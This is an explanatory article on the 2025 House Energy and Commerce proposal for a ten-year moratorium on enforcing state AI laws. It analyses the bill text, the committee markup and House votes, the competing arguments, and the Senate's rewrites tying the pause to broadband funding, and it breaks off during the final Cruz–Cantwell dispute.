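# House Energy and Commerce leaders and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

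## What would the moratorium have done to state AI laws?

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by chair Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into that year's budget bill. The drafters headed the clause "Moratorium", and the ban became known by that name. The House passed the bill with the ban in it on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban (Tene, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, 2025), and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later.

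The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so conflicting state rules give way. Congress can preempt expressly, with a clause naming the kind of state law it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption, either because a state law conflicts with a federal one or because Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for the states. *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025), by the Rutgers law professor Goodman, points out that Congress had seen hundreds of AI bills and still had not regulated the subject in substance. Courts therefore had little basis for inferring preemption in 2025, and any override would have to be express.

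The committee put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill can pass the Senate by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Congress starts the process by instructing committees to change spending or revenue in their own areas, then combines their texts into one bill. Energy and Commerce, which covers energy, the environment, health and communications, was instructed to cut $880 billion over ten years, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis*, written for a privacy professionals' association. The AI clause was in the communications part of the committee's text.

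A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a markup (the session at which members debate, amend and vote on a bill) and normally supplies the text that members work from. Subcommittee chairs run the hearings in their own areas. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, can offer amendments and demand recorded votes but cannot stop a united majority. At the May markup, the ranking member, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, moved to strike the moratorium as a "giveaway to big tech" (DLA Piper, *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress*, 2025), but his motion failed.

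### Section 43201, clause by clause

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published its draft, *Title IV—Energy and Commerce* (2025), on 11 May. Section 43201 begins by appropriating $500 million to the Department of Commerce, available until September 2035, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The permitted uses, listed in subsection (b), are replacing old business systems, adopting AI models that make the department more efficient, and improving cybersecurity. The appropriation gave the section a budgetary purpose, which a reconciliation bill needs. Zweifel-Keegan guessed that the committee would defend the ban as a way of helping Commerce buy AI, but noticed that nothing in the text connected the two. The ban would have applied to every state whether or not Commerce spent the money.

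Under the moratorium in subsection (c), no state or "political subdivision" (a city, a county, a school district) could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. Because the moratorium applied to enforcement, legislatures could still have passed AI laws and existing ones would have stayed on the books, but states could not have enforced them until 2035.

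The scope of "enforce" was also unclear. In *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, Brody (2025) argued that it covered private lawsuits, since a state court that decides one is applying state law. DLA Piper's lawyers were unsure whether a state could wait until the ten years ended and then enforce its law against violations committed during them.

Subsection (d) takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It defines an AI model as a software component that implements this technology and produces outputs from a defined set of inputs. An AI system is any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on AI.

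The third definition, of an automated decision system, is the broadest. It covers any computational process based on AI, machine learning, statistical models or "data analytics" that boils its results down to something simple, such as a score or a recommendation, if that output serves "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A system can meet this definition without using AI in the everyday sense. Goodman's example was a city that uses data to decide which buildings to inspect first. Brody concluded that the definition covered any meaningful use of a computer. That is the broadest reading a court might accept, but the term "data analytics" makes it hard to say where the definition stops.

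Exceptions follow the ban, under the heading "Rule of construction". In the committee's version a state could still enforce a law that met these conditions:

- its "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to make AI easier to deploy;
- its primary purpose and effect is to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement or similar procedures in a way that helps AI adoption;
- it puts no substantive requirement on AI (the text names design, performance, the handling of data, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees, then adds any "other" requirement), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats non-AI systems with comparable functions in the same manner;
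- it charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs, and falls equally on comparable non-AI systems.

The conditions were joined by "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all of them to survive. Brody analyzed the House-passed text, which had the same problem, and showed that almost no law could. Ordinary contract law treats AI like everything else but fails because its main purpose is not to promote AI, while a law subsidizing AI fails because it gives AI special treatment.

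Most lawyers who summarized the text that month, including Zweifel-Keegan and Covington's lawyers at Inside Global Tech, read the conditions as alternatives. That reading is surely closer to what the committee meant, but it also fails if taken literally, because it would exempt any law that charged no fee, and most AI laws charge none. A court would have had to correct the wording before applying it.

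### What the House changed

The text that passed on 22 May, the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, differs from the committee's in several places.

| | Committee text, 11 May | House-passed text, 22 May | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws covered | Any law "regulating" AI | Any law of the state or its localities "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI | Made clear that states could still enforce federal law; otherwise small |
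| Systems covered | All | Those "entered into interstate commerce" | Tied the ban to Congress's power over interstate commerce |
| Laws that promote AI | Removing obstacles and streamlining procedures are separate conditions | Either one is enough | Loosened one of the "and" problems, left the others |
| Criminal law | No exemption | Exempt where a violation carries a criminal penalty | Let prosecutions continue |
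| "AI system" | Includes "software" and "application" | Both words gone | Small, since "data system" and "tool" remain |
| Commerce Department money | Available to September 2035 | Available to September 2034 | One year less to spend it |

Commentators disagree about how much the interstate-commerce phrase narrowed the ban. Brody thought it did very little, because the Supreme Court reads interstate commerce broadly and almost anything online crosses a state line. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a law-by-law review for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the phrase as a greater limit. It rates two laws on state agencies' own use of AI, one from California and one from New Hampshire, as unlikely to be preempted, on the ground that they do not regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. That rating may understate the ban's reach, because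 the phrase in the House text describes the AI system rather than its use, and an agency that buys a chatbot from an out-of-state vendor is using a system that has entered interstate commerce.

The criminal exemption had more effect. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that it came out of talks with consumer protection groups and was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and keep criminal penalties for abuses of AI. It is also the only exception that clearly applies on its own, because the drafters separated it from the rest with an "or". As a side effect, a legislature could have tried to keep a civil AI rule in force by making violations a misdemeanor.

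### Three laws under the House text

The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the law that industry criticized most. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, those that help decide matters such as hiring, lending or housing, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, conduct impact assessments and adopt risk-management policies. The House text would have blocked it. The act regulates AI systems by name, and companies sell those systems across state lines. The clause protecting generally applicable laws would not have covered it, because it imposes "documentation" and "other" requirements on AI that comparable non-AI systems do not face. The criminal exemption would not have applied either, because the state attorney general enforces the act through civil penalties. Haykel rated it "likely" to be voided, and Zweifel-Keegan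 named it as the sort of law the moratorium seemed to target. The only remaining defense would have been to treat the exceptions as alternatives and argue that the act charges no fee, which no judge would have been likely to accept.

Virginia's HB 2124, enacted in March 2025, makes it a crime to use synthetic content, including deepfakes, for fraud or defamation, and lets the person depicted sue for damages. The criminal provision was clearly exempt from the moratorium. But the words "to the extent that" applied the exemption provision by provision, so it did not carry over to the civil one. Haykel thought the moratorium would "possibly" block the right to sue. A state could argue that such a law regulates how people use a tool's output, not the tool itself. Haykel raised that distinction about a Wisconsin law on political ads, but it was unclear whether a court would accept it. Under the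 committee's original text, it would have been uncertain whether Virginia could enforce even the criminal provision.

It is disputed whether the moratorium would have stopped states from applying general consumer-protection laws to AI. This question mattered most in practice because states were already applying such laws to AI. California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and does not mention AI. The dispute would arise if a lender's chatbot misstated the interest rate on a loan and the attorney general sued under that law.

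The lender would first argue that the suit applies a law "regulating" an AI system. Brody would agree that a general law regulates an AI system as soon as someone applies it to one. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favored a pause on state AI rules, offered the state a counterargument. Courts presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law, so if the wording is ambiguous, they might limit the ban to laws directly about AI.

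If that failed, the state would turn to the exception for generally applicable laws, but the wording makes that exception hard to use. The law has to apply "in the same manner" to non-AI "models and systems" with comparable functions. A human loan officer is not obviously a "system", and it is unclear what other software would count, because the definition of an automated decision system covers so much of it. The "and" is again a problem, because it means the law's primary purpose must also be to promote AI, which is not the primary purpose of a fraud statute.

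At a subcommittee hearing the day before the House vote, IAPP reported, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, said that where consumer-protection laws on fraud and deception do not single out AI, "the states will be free to do that." Zweifel-Keegan also thought the ban was designed to spare technology-neutral laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, said in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) that an exception could reasonably be read to save state privacy law, but that relying on courts to agree was risky. The committee probably intended what Obernolte described, but its wording would have given any well-funded defendant a serious argument that the moratorium also blocked laws that do not single out AI.

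Haykel reviewed 16 state laws and judged that the moratorium would likely have voided six, might have voided eight and was unlikely to have voided two. The eight include children's online-safety laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah, which Haykel did not think the drafters meant to target.

### A ban with no federal rules behind it

Section 43201 imposed no duties on AI companies and directed no agency to write any. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, mistakenly treats the key terms as undefined, but rightly contrasts the section with aviation, where federal law displaces state rules and a federal regulator replaces them. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, objected in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* that the House was proposing to erase state protections without offering a federal replacement.

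Supporters had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and e-commerce for three years. Goodman thought the comparison weak because AI regulation, unlike taxes, is not a well-defined target. Goodman also thought three years a plausible time for Congress to learn something, but called ten "virtually forever in AI time". Goodman also doubted that Congress had power over AI that never leaves a state, such as a Tennessee company's product for Tennessee schools. The House had tried to avoid this last problem by limiting the moratorium to AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", which would have excluded a product that stayed in Tennessee.

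The more serious legal doubt came from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Under the Supreme Court's rule against "commandeering", which is based on that amendment, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not ban the betting itself. The moratorium's clause beginning "no State … may enforce" looks much like that law. In *House commerce committee floats 10 year moratorium on state level AI enforcement*, Bracy reports that Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, said the moratorium was in tension with *Murphy*. Goodman agreed.

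Riggs's *Moratoria After Murphy* makes the fullest case that a moratorium could survive *Murphy*, though it calls broad preemption without a federal standard a bad idea. The *Murphy* opinion warns against being misled by a statute's phrasing. Like the moratorium, the Airline Deregulation Act forbids states to enforce certain laws, and the Court reads it as giving airlines a right against state interference. Riggs argued that an AI moratorium could likewise give people and companies a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. Riggs also noted that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because there was too little federal regulation behind it.

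The hardest objection Riggs had to answer was that banning only new laws would leave people in different states with different rights. Section 43201 avoided this problem by suspending both old and new laws. The airline example still did not fully fit the moratorium, because the Court described the airlines' freedom as subject to federal constraints, and the moratorium included none written for AI. Riggs advised anyone drafting another moratorium to write the clause as an immunity for private persons, without addressing the states at all.

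## Who put the moratorium into the House bill, and who fought it there?

The idea of a fixed pause on AI regulation was a year old when the committee took it up. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces it to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called for a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024. Thierer thought that legislators did not yet know which AI problems needed new laws, and that they should find out while existing laws dealt with any harm.

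The R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* used the Internet Tax Freedom Act as one model for the pause. Thierer's plan was broader than the House's because it would have limited new federal rules as well as state ones. It was also narrower, because it would have left the states some of their traditional fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement, and was aimed at new regulation rather than laws already in force.

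Thierer put the idea to Guthrie's committee on 3 April 2025, in reply to a request for comments from its privacy working group. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) wrote that Congress could preempt state AI laws outright, but that its members might not agree on what a federal framework should contain, and a moratorium could get around that problem. Thierer saw the difficulty of agreeing on federal rules as the reason for a ban, while critics later treated the lack of such rules as its main defect.

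Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used the phrase at a hearing on 8 May, when he asked four technology executives whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I'm not sure what a 10-year learning period means", but liked the idea of a single light-touch federal approach, and the others agreed. Cruz also cited the 1998 ban on internet taxes, which he described as a ten-year ban. It was initially set for three years, and Congress did not make it permanent until 2016.

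Guthrie released the House text three days later, on Sunday 11 May. Asked where the AI language came from, he said it originated with Jay Obernolte and members of the House AI Task Force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. The task force, a bipartisan group of 24 members that Obernolte had co-chaired in the previous Congress, no longer existed. Guthrie did not name the other members.

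The task force had not proposed a ban. According to Pallone, the preemption chapter in its December 2024 report advised Congress to study the question and define precisely what any preemption would cover. No public record shows how the idea of a ban reached Obernolte, or whether Thierer's comments influenced the text. When asked on 14 May about coordination with House Republicans, Cruz said only that discussions were "ongoing".

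### Who did what on the committee

Guthrie decided what went into the committee's text and presided over the markup. He publicly argued that the ban protected the $500 million for federal AI systems from state laws that could get in the way, Bracy reports in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Obernolte was the main drafter and defended the ban in detail.

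Richard Hudson of North Carolina chaired the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, which had jurisdiction over the part of the bill containing the ban, but he played only a small role in the AI debate. An unsigned summary of the session, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), describes Hudson responding to Democratic amendments on 911 systems, broadband subsidies, cybersecurity training and conflicts of interest. Obernolte and Laurel Lee of Florida responded to the AI amendment.

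On 4 June, after the House had passed the bill, Hudson chaired a hearing on AI in communications. In his opening statement, published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), he asked for the same "light regulatory touch" that the early internet had received, but did not mention the moratorium. Pallone and Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, both attacked the moratorium, and Pallone added that Democrats were trying to get it ruled out of order in the Senate. Chip Pickering, a former Republican member of the committee who ran the trade association INCOMPAS, supported a "temporary moratorium" while Congress wrote a national framework.

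Gus Bilirakis of Florida chaired the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May. The subcommittee had scheduled the hearing before the moratorium became public, but members spent much of it arguing about the ban. The transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), shows that Bilirakis never mentioned the moratorium aloud. He said that long-standing consumer laws already regulated AI, that Congress should be careful about adding obligations, and that heavy-handed rules could stop the next great American company from getting started. Those views fit the ban, but no public source shows that Bilirakis or Hudson helped draft it.

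Pallone led the opposition, with the committee's 24 Democrats against its 30 Republicans.

### The markup and the House votes

The markup began at 2 p.m. on Tuesday 13 May and lasted 26 hours. The committee took the bill in four parts and reached the communications part late on Tuesday night, after energy and environment. Democrats offered five amendments to that part. Pallone offered the last one, to strike the moratorium, and the debate on it ran into Wednesday morning.

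Pallone argued that the ban would leave states "powerless" against harmful algorithms. Matsui called it a "slap in the face to American consumers" and listed California laws against harms that no federal law clearly covered. Kathy Castor of Florida called it a "shocking surprise addition" to a tax bill and read out protest letters from advocacy groups, including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports.

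Lori Trahan of Massachusetts gave the sharpest speech, which her office published in full in *Trahan Rips GOP Giveaway to Big Tech Billionaires in Reconciliation Package*. She said the same bill would make people file paperwork to prove they were working before they could keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, while technology companies "won't have to show their work at all". She also asked Republicans why they expected Congress to pass an AI law when it had failed to pass one on privacy or children's online safety.

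Obernolte agreed that "no one believes that AI should be unregulated" and said Congress "needs to get its act together". But he argued that regulation was Congress's job, and that the ban would keep conflicting state laws from hampering the use of the federal money in the meantime. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said preemption might be appropriate for AI, but thought ten years was too long.

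The amendment failed 24–29. Trahan's office said that every Republican on the committee voted no, but the tally is one short of that, so one Republican must have missed the vote. The communications part, which contained the moratorium, then passed 29–24. Some reports give 30–24, but the committee's official record of actions, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), shows that 30–24 was the vote on the health part the following afternoon. After losing on AI, Pallone moved to break until 9 a.m. and lost that vote 24–29 too.

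Two days later, on 16 May, the House Budget Committee voted the bill down, but Republican leaders revived it within days. Guthrie and Pallone spent most of the night before Bilirakis's hearing at the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, and colleagues read out their opening statements. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, complained that the subcommittee should have held this discussion before the committee voted.

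The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May, with one member voting present according to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*. The vote was on the whole package, including the tax cuts and Medicaid provisions, so it is weak evidence of how many members wanted the AI clause.

### The patchwork and the thousand bills

Supporters' main argument was that AI companies sell across state lines and could not cope with 50 sets of rules. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, reading the opening statement for Guthrie, said state bills differed in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. Thierer testified that states could not even agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. Obernolte argued that AI was just the kind of interstate commerce that the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that even the European Union,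 which supporters of the ban held up as a warning, would never let its member states regulate AI separately.

Colorado was the moratorium supporters' best example. Governor Polis, a Democrat, had warned when he signed the state's AI act that it would create "a complex compliance regime". He now supported a federal moratorium, though a spokesman said he would prefer one of two to four years.

Democrats accepted much of this. Trahan said that a patchwork was bad for businesses and consumers. Darren Soto of Florida agreed that the committee's job was to write one law for the whole country, but pointed out that it kept failing to, and that the states filled the gap. Kim Schrier of Washington thought Republicans should pass national protections before dealing with preemption.

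Supporters had little evidence of what the patchwork of state laws cost. Their figures came from Europe, such as an estimate of €330,000 to comply with one element of the EU's AI Act. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Heather what conflicting state laws would cost. Heather did not think good data existed, even for Colorado's law, because states were not yet enforcing such laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that state laws had nothing in common with the European one. Kak estimated that about half of the states' proposals concerned deepfakes, and said that another common kind would require telling people when AI was being used on them.

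To show that the problem was urgent, Guthrie, Obernolte and Thierer all cited more than 1,000 state AI bills introduced since January. That number is about right if it includes every bill that mentions or touches on AI. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, counted 1,208 by the end of the year, up from 634 in 2024. But states enacted only 144 of the 2025 bills (12%) and 99 of the 2024 bills (16%), and the 2024 rate was already known when the committee voted.

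The count also depends on how a tracker defines an AI bill. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that its list combines the interests of many clients, who define AI legislation differently. Thierer's figure for 2024 was 743, over a hundred more than MultiState's.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He found that roughly 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. That leaves around 60 in every thousand that do. Adler also noted that about 80% of state bills never become law, and at that rate a dozen of the 60 would pass.

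Others who examined the bills behind the headline number reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, using an earlier MultiState count, found 26 laws enacted in 2025 that directly regulated AI companies. Its total is higher than Adler's figures would suggest, partly because a law can regulate companies that use AI without placing any duty on those that develop it. A PolitiFact analysis published by Poynter (2025) found that most of the AI laws states had enacted by June 2025 covered matters such as health care, government use, crime, employment and elections.

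So the figure of 1,000 greatly exaggerated what companies would have to comply with. Even so, a single demanding law in a large state can change how a company operates everywhere. Kevin Frazier and Thierer made a better argument in Lawfare, objecting to leaving trial courts to work out what "reasonable care" means in developing an AI model. Their objection applies to a few broad laws, which Congress could have preempted by name without suspending the rest.

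### Small firms and China

Supporters also said the moratorium would help small companies most. Obernolte told the May hearing that large companies could afford lawyers to follow a thousand state laws, but "two innovators in a garage" could not. Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst, who had once run a digital-asset company, recalled how hard it was to compete with a bigger rival while complying with each state's rules. Obernolte counted him as a supporter of the moratorium "with some caveats", but Bhargava never endorsed it in his spoken testimony. He asked for a federal framework and was willing to make AI developers disclose basic facts about their models, as long as the requirement stayed minimal.

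Kak replied that small businesses also buy AI, and would lose protection from sellers who made false claims about it. Trahan said at the markup that Meta and Google had long asked for a ban like this one. Both sides could be right, since a large company can afford to comply with state laws and still prefer not to. But the text made no distinction by company size. If small firms had been the main concern, the drafters could have exempted them from state rules and left the largest companies covered.

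Republicans mentioned China in nearly every speech. Guthrie said in March that America would lose its lead if it were to "regulate like Europe or California regulates". At the hearing Bhargava said Chinese models were 85 to 90% of the way to the best American ones, and that falling behind by even a few months mattered because models changed every three to six months.

Trahan answered that Europe lagged for other reasons too, and that American success was due in large part to research funding, immigration and lenient bankruptcy law. Bhargava agreed that all of these mattered but said regulation had also held Europe back. Neither side could show how state laws had affected American AI. Heather testified that private investment in AI in 2024 was 12 times as high in the United States as in China, in a year when states enacted dozens of AI laws. That does little to settle the question, because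 the broadest of those laws, Colorado's, was not due to take effect until 2026.

### Pallone's case and the replies to it

Pallone objected mainly that Republicans were suspending state protections with no national bill ready to replace them. He also doubted that a federal law would help much under an administration that was dismissing technical experts and weakening independent regulators.

Thierer replied that existing law already covered most AI harms, and quoted the Massachusetts attorney general as saying that the state's consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws applied to AI. When 40 attorneys general asked Congress to drop the ban, Obernolte called part of their argument "spurious" because the text exempted broad laws like these, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). Drafting problems in section 43201 made the exemption much less secure than Obernolte suggested,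 which also weakened Thierer's reply.

Kak argued instead that general laws mostly work after the harm is done. Kak cited a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. Kak said no lawsuit could remedy that death, so some products needed rules in advance.

Republicans pointed to the TAKE IT DOWN Act as proof that Congress could act. President Trump had signed it two days before the hearing, after the House passed it by 409 to 2. It makes online platforms remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within two days of a request. Kak noted that the states had legislated on deepfakes well before Congress did.

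The two sides also drew opposite lessons from the failure of a bipartisan federal privacy bill in 2024. Pallone and Trahan said that House Republican leaders had blocked it under pressure from technology companies, and expected an AI bill to fail the same way. Bilirakis replied that when Democrats ran the House, their leaders had blocked an earlier privacy bill that had cleared the committee. Obernolte blamed the states, which had passed their own privacy laws and then fought any federal law that would override them. He argued that a moratorium would stop the same thing from happening with AI.

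Much therefore depended on whether a ban would make Congress more likely to pass an AI law. Obernolte thought it would, because it would send the message that "everyone needs to be motivated to come to the table", but Trahan thought it would remove a reason to act. Trahan's view is more convincing, because technology companies want relief from state laws more than anything else in a federal AI law, and the moratorium would have given them that without requiring anything in return. The pressure to negotiate would have fallen on the states and on members who wanted regulation.

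Obernolte wanted the ban to be short. "I would love to see this be months, not years," he said at the hearing, and at the markup he described it as applying only until Congress passed its own preemptive law. But the text the House approved the next day set the period at ten years, with no clause to end it sooner if Congress acted.

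## Why did the Senate vote 99–1 to remove it?

The moratorium faced a procedural problem in the Senate, the Byrd rule, which stops the majority from using reconciliation to pass ordinary legislation without the usual 60 votes. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, explains that each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that the change must not be "merely incidental" to the provision's other purposes. Any senator can object to a provision that fails this test. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, keeping the provision takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the rules, hears both parties in advance, and the majority normally deletes any provision she finds in violation.

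A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. But under the Byrd rule, a provision with no budget effect of its own can stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that does have one. The House implicitly relied on this exception through Guthrie's argument that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for the Commerce Department to use its $500 million to update its computer systems with AI.

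Weil rejected this answer. State laws might affect what agencies pay for AI products, but only indirectly, and a department can update its computers without suspending every state's AI laws for ten years. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a higher minimum wage in a reconciliation bill, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to affect the budget substantially, and the moratorium's budget effects were much harder to find. Republicans could have overruled the parliamentarian by simple majority, but John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already said that doing so for taxes and border security would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

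### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee wrote this part of the Senate bill, tried to solve the problem by turning the ban into a condition on a grant from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that helps states extend broadband. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), his text of 5 June dropped the House's ban and added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure, open only to states that paused their AI rules. A condition on spending is much easier to defend under the Byrd rule than a freestanding ban, and it also eased the commandeering problem because a state can refuse a grant.

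The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision on Saturday 21 June. Covington's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) called her decision a surprise. Axios (2025) reported that the text she approved used the term "temporary pause" instead of "moratorium".

Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz said that the condition covered only the new $500 million, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, his committee's ranking member, said that it covered the whole fund. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell pointed to a clause that blocked new commitments of money under "this section", meaning the entire BEAD statute, until a state complied with the pause. Commerce had already committed the original grants to the states, but the states had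 not yet committed them to the companies that would build the networks, so by her reading, the clause would have frozen that money. Another clause let Commerce take back grants from states that did not comply, and the AI condition would apply to any of that money it awarded again.

Cantwell cited Utah, which had a $317 million grant and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. In her reading, Utah could have lost the grant for enforcing that law even if it never asked for any of the new money. If Commerce had divided the new money in the same proportions as the original fund, Utah would have received less than $4 million of it.

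Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would probably read the text as Cantwell did. They also noted that the pause was worded as a flat prohibition, like the one in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore have sued to stop a state from enforcing its law, whether or not Commerce did anything. They argued that a right for companies that are not party to a grant cannot be a necessary condition of the grant.

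Cruz released new text on 25 June and stressed that the pause was voluntary. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the pause applied only to the $500 million (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". It could hardly do that if the states with the strictest laws could turn the money down. Lutnick's department would have run the program, so his remark made Cantwell's worry more plausible.

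The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'* reports that MacDonough met Cruz and Cantwell that night and asked for a rewrite. On Friday 27 June she ruled that the provision complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to a statement by Senate Democrats quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). "The issue is settled," Cruz said. But the provision that satisfied the Byrd rule was much weaker than the House's. By Cruz's own account, California could have kept all its AI laws by giving up a small grant.

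### Opposition from Republican states

Guthrie was still defending the moratorium on 24 June, when he told a Media Institute lunch in Washington that he hoped it would pass the Senate because "we have to beat China" and doing so required the right regulatory structure. He responded to state leaders who objected that Congress had no rules of its own to offer by saying, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025).

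Guthrie was less committed to the ban's ten-year length. Communications Daily's *Guthrie Plans Cable Act 'Update'; More AI Moratorium Changes Possible* reports that he was unsure the final bill would keep it and wanted "enough time for Congress to do its work" on a federal standard. Like Obernolte, he was describing a shorter ban than the one the House had passed.

The most damaging opposition came from Republican governors. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former press secretary to Trump, led 17 of them in a letter asking Congress to drop the provision, which they said would harm their ability to protect people in their states. The 40 attorneys general who had already written to Congress came from both parties. On 18 June, those of Washington and Tennessee joined Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at an online roundtable on the harm to consumers. MeriTalk's *Senate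 Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* also mentions a letter from more than 260 state lawmakers.

Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old whose death Kak had described to the House in May. Garcia, who was suing the chatbot's maker, wrote that without federal rules, the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

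Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill in May but now said she was "100 percent opposed" to the AI provision and would vote against a final bill that contained it. Leaders could not ignore her, because the House had passed its version by a single vote and would have to approve the Senate's version.

The provision had powerful backers too. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and says that White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main trade groups for manufacturers and retailers also supported it.

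The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that four Republican senators firmly opposed the moratorium: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Paul saw it as federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting. Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and recording artists, especially Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, these four Republican votes would be just enough to remove it.

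### The last three days

On the evening of Sunday 29 June, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz. The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), cut the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It left out the House's separate exemption for criminal laws.

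The text also dealt with part of Cantwell's complaint about BEAD, since the freeze on new commitments now applied only to the $500 million. But if a state took any of that money and then broke the pause, Commerce could still take back the state's "grant funds", and the text didn't limit this to the new money. Utah, for example, could have put $317 million at risk by accepting less than $4 million.

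Cantwell objected that Lutnick might not leave states a choice about taking the new money. He had to approve their final broadband plans, and she said he could refuse any that did not include it. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that she was "still wrong" (*Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025).

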